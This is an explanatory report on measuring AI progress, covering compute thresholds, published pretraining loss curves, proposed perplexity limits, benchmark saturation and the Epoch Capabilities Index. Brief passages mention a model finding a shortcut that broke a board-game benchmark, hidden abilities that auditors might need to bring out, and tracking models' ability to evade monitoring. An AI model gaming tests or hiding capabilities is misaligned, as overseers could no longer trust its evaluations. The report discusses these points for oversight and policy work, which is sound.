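The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties to test it and report incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The example model above, at 2.4×10^25 FLOP, exceeds only the EU threshold.

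Suppose now that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold in a year. A developer could then reach the same capability with:

2.4×10^25 ÷ 6 = 4×10^24 FLOP

A fixed compute threshold does not correspond to a fixed level of capability, because training becomes more efficient over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by more than a factor of ten in about 15 months, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP would then need less than 10^25. A new model with that capability would be as useful and as dangerous as the old one, but would fall below thresholds set at either level. A model under a threshold may therefore be stronger than last year's models above it.

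The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a single capability score, calculated from its results on many benchmarks, and assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that one company had trained in the same way at different sizes, and they had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. They then worked out b for the frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

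e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold gain, and the researchers don't know why the two differ so much. In the worked example, the compute needed after a year could be anywhere from the original 2.4×10^25 down to about 5×10^23.

The formula also assumes that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical counterexample in which mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. In that case, no single yearly rate would be right for both small and large developers.

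In practice, b is whatever the formula doesn't attribute to compute. That can include better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. It also includes errors in the compute figures. If outsiders overestimate a recent model's compute by a factor of four, they will attribute too much of its performance to compute and underestimate the improvement in efficiency.

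### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. He also thought that a developer that did nothing to limit its own pace might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations.

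Anthropic had corrected an estimate before, when it contacted a writer to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the writer's account.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, revised his figures after the 2026 disclosure. He had guessed that the early Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which by the formula above comes to 3×10^26 FLOP. His new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7×10^25 FLOP. Both guesses had to fit the price Anthropic charged for using the models, and he made the smaller model fit by assuming that Anthropic's chips ran less efficiently. Even a careful outsider could therefore be wrong by a factor of four with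 nothing in the public evidence to show it.

Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. But Kaplan's figure is still far below the public trend. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it would reach about 2.5×10^27 FLOP in 2026, 25 times the 10^26 ceiling Kaplan gave for most of that year's Claude models. Judging developers by training compute alone would have placed Anthropic well behind, even though its models were among the best available.

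The disclosure weakens compute thresholds more as a warning of dangerous capabilities than as a way to choose which developers to regulate. A developer that plans a run of 10^26 FLOP almost certainly has the money and skill to build a powerful model, and a law can reasonably require it to publish a safety plan. But a smaller run no longer gives much reassurance. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to 机器之心. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same problem would return after about 15 months.

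This problem is harder for international agreements, because some proposals rely on monitoring every chip cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that the disclosure was very bad news for such plans, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train such a model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP and knowledge of those methods to match it.

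### Capability gained after pretraining

The formula 6 × N × D covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning. Outsiders seldom know how many tasks a model attempted during reinforcement learning or how long each attempt was, though this stage can have a large effect on capability. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

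The training figure doesn't include inference compute. Running a model takes about 2 × N operations per token, because there are no weights to correct. The example model would use about 4×10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning about a hard problem. If a user ran a hundred attempts and kept the best, the model would use a hundred times as much compute and probably solve more problems, but its training compute would still be 2.4×10^25 FLOP.

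Reasoning models combine both effects. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The first appeared in September 2024, and since then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate, so a chart of compute would not have shown the change.

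Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from getting more work out of each chip.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

A related indicator is the price of reaching a given benchmark score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that this price has been falling about 13-fold a year. It has fallen faster in some cases. In the 18 months after January 2025, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

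This fall in price differs from the sixfold gain in training efficiency because a user's price also falls when chips improve, when a small model learns from a large one by distillation, or when companies accept lower profits to win customers. It is a poor measure of how capable the best models are, since it tracks the price of a level that some model has already reached, but it does show how quickly an ability spreads. If an attack on a computer network costs $10,000 in model use and the price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost about $770 a year later and $59 a year after that. A government that has just seen a frontier model demonstrate such an attack could use the trend to estimate how soon many more people could afford one.

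### Compute as a limit on research

Compute still matters. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A final training run may need little compute because the company has already used far more to find out how to reduce it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

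software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI quadruples the labour but compute stays the same, progress is only 2.1 times as fast, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If compute quadruples as well, progress is four times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and compute would matter less if researchers could learn most of what they need from very small experiments. Davidson's example suggests that they can't always, since a method that helps by only 10% in a small run might look hardly worth pursuing.

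On this view, regulators who look only at the size of single training runs are tracking the wrong quantity, because a company's total research compute would better indicate how fast its models are likely to improve. Total research compute is harder to observe, however. Outsiders can see that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, but not how much of it pays for experiments and how much for serving customers. For that they need company records, such as the snapshot of its compute allocation that Anthropic has published.

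## Pretraining loss: how well models predict text

Training compute measures the size of a training run but not how well the developer used that compute. Pretraining loss reflects both, because a bigger run and a better method each lower it. Developers rarely publish it, but OpenAI and then Anthropic released their loss curves in late 2026.

### Calculating loss and perplexity

To measure loss, researchers take a text that the model has not seen and have the model predict it one token at a time. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers record the probability of the token that does come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. After "I really like", the researchers look up the probability the model gave to "chocolate". The loss, or cross-entropy loss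 in full, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. A correct token with a probability of 100% adds nothing to the total. One with 50% adds 0.69 and one with 1% adds 4.61, so the loss rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong. Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale:

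perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so OpenAI calls it log-perplexity.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.50, which is a perplexity of 1.65 and a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 61% for the correct token. If the loss falls by 0.022, the perplexity falls to 1.61 and the probability rises to 62%. If the loss falls by 0.156, the perplexity falls to 1.41 and the probability rises to 71%.

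A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a computer can store the tokens the model expects in very little space. Pachocki believes that progress in training compressors is the key to understanding how AI advances. Some predictions require a lot of understanding. To predict the last line of a proof, a model has to follow the argument, and to predict how a programmer fixed a bug, it has to see what was wrong. But many tokens are easy to predict, such as brackets, common words or names that appeared a line earlier, so the average loss is a poor measure of how well the model predicts the few hard ones.

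### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). It has tested every model from GPT-3.5 onward on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. Private code makes a good test because a model can't have memorised it from the internet. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, called the codebase their best test of this kind and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

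On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.69) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.48), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76 (2.14), began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Two days later METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

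The sevenfold figure is imprecise. METR found that the loss had fallen between four and ten times as fast since early 2026, depending on how it fitted the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steep part of the line covers only about nine months, in which a rate of 0.156 a year amounts to a fall of about 0.12, so small errors in dating matter. If OpenAI had finished the first of these models three months earlier than the chart suggests, the same fall would have taken twelve months, making the yearly rate 0.12 and the speed-up about fivefold. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, whose loss is lower still.

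The loss also fell unevenly during the slow part of the line. Most of the fall before 2026 was a single drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After that the loss barely changed until GPT-5.3, except for GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that reached 0.876. One could equally describe the history as a fast fall, a pause of almost three years and another fast fall.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

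The speed-up needs explaining, because scaling laws would lead us to expect a slowdown. In the earlier example, where loss starts at 2.00 and can't go below 1, increasing compute fivefold each year would reduce loss by 0.15 in the first year, 0.13 in the second and 0.11 in the third.

AI may have begun to speed up AI research. If so, the loss could keep falling quickly or fall even faster, because better models would help to build their successors. OpenAI's account gives this explanation only limited support. The Rupture Brief reports Pachocki as saying that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme. He thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which implies that it had not yet happened in 2026.

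gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It solved the problem with a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the improvements it had accumulated and make use of computing power that it had acquired in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for a large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat.

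Earlier evidence also points to a stall. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes very little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times more compute, but OpenAI retired it, and developers shifted their effort to reinforcement learning.

Larger training runs could account for part of the fall under either explanation. To find out how much, Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates. If the new models lay on the same curve as the old ones, OpenAI would only have used more compute, whereas models below the curve would mean it had found better methods. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures.

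The break could also come partly from the way OpenAI measured the loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and GPT-4o used another with a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If the first divides the file into 250 tokens and the second into 225, their average losses are 0.90 and 1.00, so the second looks worse. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If it didn't, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 more than the chart suggests, and the pause looks flatter than it was. However, a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

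OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Every model is tested on the same text, so some of the errors cancel when one model's loss is subtracted from another's, but the text may still suit some models better. Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train on more code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their general improvement. Vladimir Ivanov measured the perplexity of publicly available models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the main result. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

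These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts.

| Main cause | What would probably happen next | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Loss keeps falling fast, or falls faster | Records of which pretraining advances came from AI |
| OpenAI recovered from a stall | The fall slows once OpenAI has used its accumulated improvements | A weaker break, or none, at companies that had no stall |
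| Larger training runs | The fall depends on how fast OpenAI can add compute | Old and new models on one curve of loss against compute |
| Faults in the measurement | The break shrinks when researchers use a better test | Loss per character on several kinds of text |

### Anthropic's curve and the problem of comparison

Anthropic's data provide a partial check. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, and METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That roughly fits the idea that much of OpenAI's break was the end of a stall. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, so something else, such as more compute or help from AI, probably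 contributed too.

Nobody can tell from the two curves which company has the better pretrained model, because each company tests on its own code. Suppose one model is tested on both codebases. In the first, half the tokens belong to standard phrases that any model predicts almost perfectly, and the model's average loss on the other half is 1.8, so its overall loss is about 0.90. In the second, three quarters of the tokens belong to standard phrases, so if the model's average loss on the rest is still 1.8, its overall loss is about 0.45.

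According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. Even slopes need to be compared with care. If the model in this example improves until its loss on the harder tokens is 1.6, its overall loss falls by 0.10 on the first test and by 0.05 on the second. Both are falls of 11%, but the percentages match only because the two codebases differ in nothing except their share of easy tokens.

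A shared test would solve much of this problem. Its owner would have to keep it secret from developers and add new text regularly. The owner would also have to measure loss per character, so that differences between tokenizers didn't matter. The test would need several kinds of text, since a model might otherwise do well mainly because its training data resembled the test.

### What loss leaves out

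Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while barely changing its pretraining loss. oaoage lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, including their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

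GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores 12 points below o3. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that written reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

Loss can therefore stay flat while AI improves quickly, as it did at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss may also fall quickly without AI improving quickly. METR has found no break in general capability indices that matches the break in OpenAI's loss.

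Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but the loss can't show whether these will include designing a pathogen or breaking into a network.

The range suggests how much time is left. The fall from 0.76 to that range would take about five to six months at METR's fast rate of 0.156 a year, or about two and a half to four years at the slow rate of 0.022 a year. Which estimate a government plans for depends on which explanation of the break it believes.

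### Limiting AI development by perplexity

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Tenobrus, a METR employee whose personal comment Mowshowitz quotes, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for such limits than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Efficiency gains can lower the loss without any increase in compute, so a compute threshold would not detect them.

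Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties. Results are hard to compare between companies, perplexity isn't tied to tests that developers can act on, it doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Some tokens are impossible to predict, such as a name that a programmer chose arbitrarily, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A model with a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code would be close to the limit of what pretraining could achieve if that minimum were 0.65, but far from it if the minimum were 0.30.

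A limit could also give developers, who normally want a low loss, a reason to make their loss look higher than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could also change the tokenizer, training data or training objective in ways that raise the measured loss but also have a legitimate purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might also have to train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

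Even an honest limit would slow AI progress only partly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much capability would still rise. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The smallest had 8 billion parameters and the largest a trillion. He measured the perplexity of the base model behind each one and fitted a simple formula:

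capability = a + b × loss + g × release date

Capability here is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and g is the number of points it rises each year when loss stays the same. Ivanov found that g was 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

If the result held under a limit, a capability 20 points above today's level would arrive in about 2.9 years instead of 1.5. At the ends of the interval it would take 2.0 or 4.3 years, so the limit could delay it by six months to almost three years.

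Ivanov doubts that his result would hold for the leading companies' closed models. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his computer, and the estimate changes more when he uses models from only one developer. Open-weight developers can also learn from stronger closed models through distillation, but this source of improvement would run out if the closed models stopped improving. On the other hand, developers under a limit would move staff and computing power from pretraining to other methods, which could make models at a fixed perplexity improve faster than they have so far.

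One of Kaplan's main objections is that companies would scale up reinforcement learning if an agreement limited only pretraining, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". He accepts that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial. He wants developers to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than rely on loss.

Larsen and colleagues share some of these doubts. They think existing pretrained models may be good enough for developers to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, which could then probably build even smarter AI despite the limit. They also worry about an "overhang", in which researchers keep finding better pretraining methods that nobody is allowed to use while the limit holds. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without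 the limit. In the meantime, a spy or a leak could give the unused methods to someone else.

They still conclude that a limit would be good, but less so than other ways of slowing development. A delay followed by a rapid catch-up still gives people time to prepare, so the limit would be harmful overall only if the faster progress later did more harm than that time did good. They would support the idea more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They are less worried than Pachocki about comparing companies, because they think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

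Pachocki's essay doesn't say who that third party would be, so for now each company would measure its own model on its own code and decide whether it had reached the limit. Kaplan mentions independent testers and outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and suggests that regulators' scrutiny might discourage gaming.

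## Benchmarks and the indices built from them

Outsiders can run benchmarks on almost any released model, even though they can't measure the pretraining loss of most frontier models. Each benchmark stays useful only for a while, so researchers have begun to combine many of them into indices that can track progress for longer.

### Building and scoring a benchmark

Benchmark developers decide which ability to measure, collect tasks that require it, work out the correct answers and choose a rule for marking. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that they also make sure the tasks represent the ability fairly, prepare for tasks to leak, and use statistical methods to compare models. Statistical methods matter because many benchmarks are small. On a test with 41 problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

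Many authors also choose tasks because current models fail them. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model got right, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). When the test was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. Those low scores followed from how the questions were picked, so they were poor evidence of how far AI was behind human experts. Such selection can also exaggerate later progress. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and happens to fail it during selection, the question stays in, and the same model has an even chance of getting it right the next time.

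Marking is easiest when a computer can do it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how this works for a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The model can use up to a million tokens to reason and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. This method takes little work and is consistent, but it only works for problems whose answer is a number or a similar object, and a model can get the point with faulty reasoning.

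Expert markers can assess qualities that an automatic check of final answers would miss, such as whether a solution cites earlier work adequately. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty reviewers grade anonymised solutions to ten problems for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. It deducted points for wrong answers to encourage AI systems to leave a problem blank instead of guessing. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but the reviewers thought that only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. However, a ten-problem test is very coarse, and few organisations could assemble thirty mathematicians for every new model.

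### How benchmarks stop being informative

A benchmark reaches saturation when scores are so high that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, so even a much better model could solve only one more problem, and the test couldn't show how much better it is.

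In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

These faults explain little of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. If the best model at launch was as good at the faulty problems as at the sound ones, but lost the point on every faulty one, it would have scored about 8% on a corrected test instead of 5%. The faults would have mattered far more for high-scoring models. If all 19 faulty problems had wrong reference answers, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version, and people could easily have mistaken that for a limit of AI.

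Faults can also survive for years in widely used tests. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder reported giving 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They found that the answer key was wrong on 63 of 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Those 63 errors affect about 1.2% of the questions they used, which hardly matters when models score 60% but could exceed the difference between two models that both score above 95%.

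Test items can also leak into training data, for example when someone posts them online and a developer collects the page. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and it even gets credit for wrong answers if it has memorised errors in the answer key. Outsiders can seldom prove that a leak raised a score, because developers rarely publish their training data, so they can only see who had access to the test items. OpenAI, for instance, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to take its word that it didn't.

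It isn't always clear what counts as a leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 mathematics problems that were open in August 2026, so no answer key existed to leak. But they point out that a solution may already be in the literature, unnoticed, and that a model may have read it during training. A model may also combine published results in a new way, which mathematicians regard as legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom say it can be hard to judge where a particular solution falls between these cases.

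Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble those in a benchmark without using the benchmark itself. Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation when they compared each model's score on individual tests with the score predicted from its general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on the programming test. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more heavily for code and Google for images. A company may do this because its customers want models that program well. The skill is then real, but the programming score still exaggerates the model's ability at other tasks.

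Sometimes a model finds a shortcut without any such training. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark.

These problems are all long-standing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years and lists contamination and the gaming of results among the recurring flaws. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but that researchers can fix them, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Independent auditing is one practical remedy, and Epoch AI has started to review the quality of other people's benchmarks.

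### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Saturation is a problem for anyone who wants to measure the speed of progress over several years, because no single benchmark lasts that long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, who used the same scores to estimate algorithmic efficiency. They give each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and assume that:

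score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

This σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the hinted scaling laws. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the model scores 50%. The table shows the score for other gaps between ability and difficulty when the slope is one.

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points |
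| 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points |

If AI ability rose by exactly two units a year, scores on this benchmark would rise slowly for one year, quickly for the next two, and slowly again in the fourth. A flat score at the bottom or top of the scale therefore doesn't mean that AI has stopped improving or reached a limit. Most of the models tested on *FrontierMath Erdős* are at the bottom of the curve. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and the other four models solved none, so the test can't rank those four.

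The slope determines how quickly scores on a benchmark pass through its useful range. The slope depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do most of them, and the slope is steep. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, scores would take more than 14 years to rise from 2% to 98% on a benchmark with a slope of one, and about a year and a half on one with a slope of ten.

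The researchers can't observe C, D or α directly, so they estimate them from the scores. This lets them compare models that were never run on the same test. In a simplified example with two tests, both have a slope of 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0.
2. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 2.
3. The newer model scores only 12% on a hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is 4.
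4. The newest model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is 4.

The newest model is therefore four units above the old one, although they have no test in common. The comparison depends entirely on the middle model, which took both tests, so an error in either of its scores would change the estimated gap.

Ho and colleagues had many such links, since they used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so many sets of numbers fit equally well and only differences on the scale have meaning. To settle on one set, the researchers gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A yearly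 gain of 0.55 on this scale is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The published index uses the same method but a scale with larger numbers.

The fitted abilities of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time, although the method did not assume that ability rises steadily. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained about 71% of the variation on average, so a single number captures most of what these tests measure. The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where almost every model is still on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

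### Detecting a change of speed

An index that follows ability over years might also show when progress speeds up. To test how quickly it would do so, Ho and colleagues simulated progress that accelerated on a known date. The ability of the simulated models rose at a constant rate until that date and at twice that rate afterwards, while new benchmarks grew harder at a constant rate. The researchers generated benchmark scores, added random noise and gave their method only those scores. The method fitted two connected straight lines to the best models, chose the date where the lines met, and reported an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

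The method detected the doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Increasing it eightfold, from half the standard level to four times that level, made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did.

Two or three months' warning would be useful, but the method raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose that speed really doubles in 10 out of 100 periods and that the method catches every case. It would also report a doubling in about 34 of the other 90 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm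 as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. Applied to real scores, the method found a change in 2024 that fell just short of a doubling.

The simulation also simplifies in ways that probably make detection look faster than it would be in practice. It has one sharp bend, whereas a real acceleration might build up gradually. The two to three months are also counted from when the first faster-improving models have scores. If a company uses such models internally for five months before releasing one, the public index would show the acceleration seven or eight months after it began. A company can avoid the five-month delay by calculating an index for its unreleased models, as Anthropic does with its own version.

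### What the index inherits from its benchmarks

Combining benchmarks averages out some errors, but not those that most of the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of the work people pay for. If models improve faster at mathematics than at managing a project, the index will rise faster than their usefulness to a manager.

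Faulty problems also distort the scale. Suppose 38% of the problems in the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had wrong answers and the benchmark had a slope of one. A model four units above its difficulty would solve 98% of the sound problems but score only 61% overall, which the formula would convert into a gap of about 0.4 units instead of 4. Results from other benchmarks would correct some of the error, but a fault that affects all strong models alike can make progress look slower than it is.

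Leaked test questions and training aimed at popular tests raise scores more than they raise general ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimise models to do very well on specific benchmarks without making them better overall. The index also combines scores from different sources, which often tested models with different instructions, tools and amounts of computation. It counts each benchmark once, however many questions it has, so dividing one benchmark into two would double its influence.

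A single number also hides differences between skills. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that two numbers explain most of the variation in scores. One corresponds to general ability. The other is high for models that are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models. Two models with the same index can therefore present quite different risks.

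### Failures that a high average hides

Most benchmarks report the average result of single attempts. A model can have a very high average and still fail too often for some kinds of work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) examines this with tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

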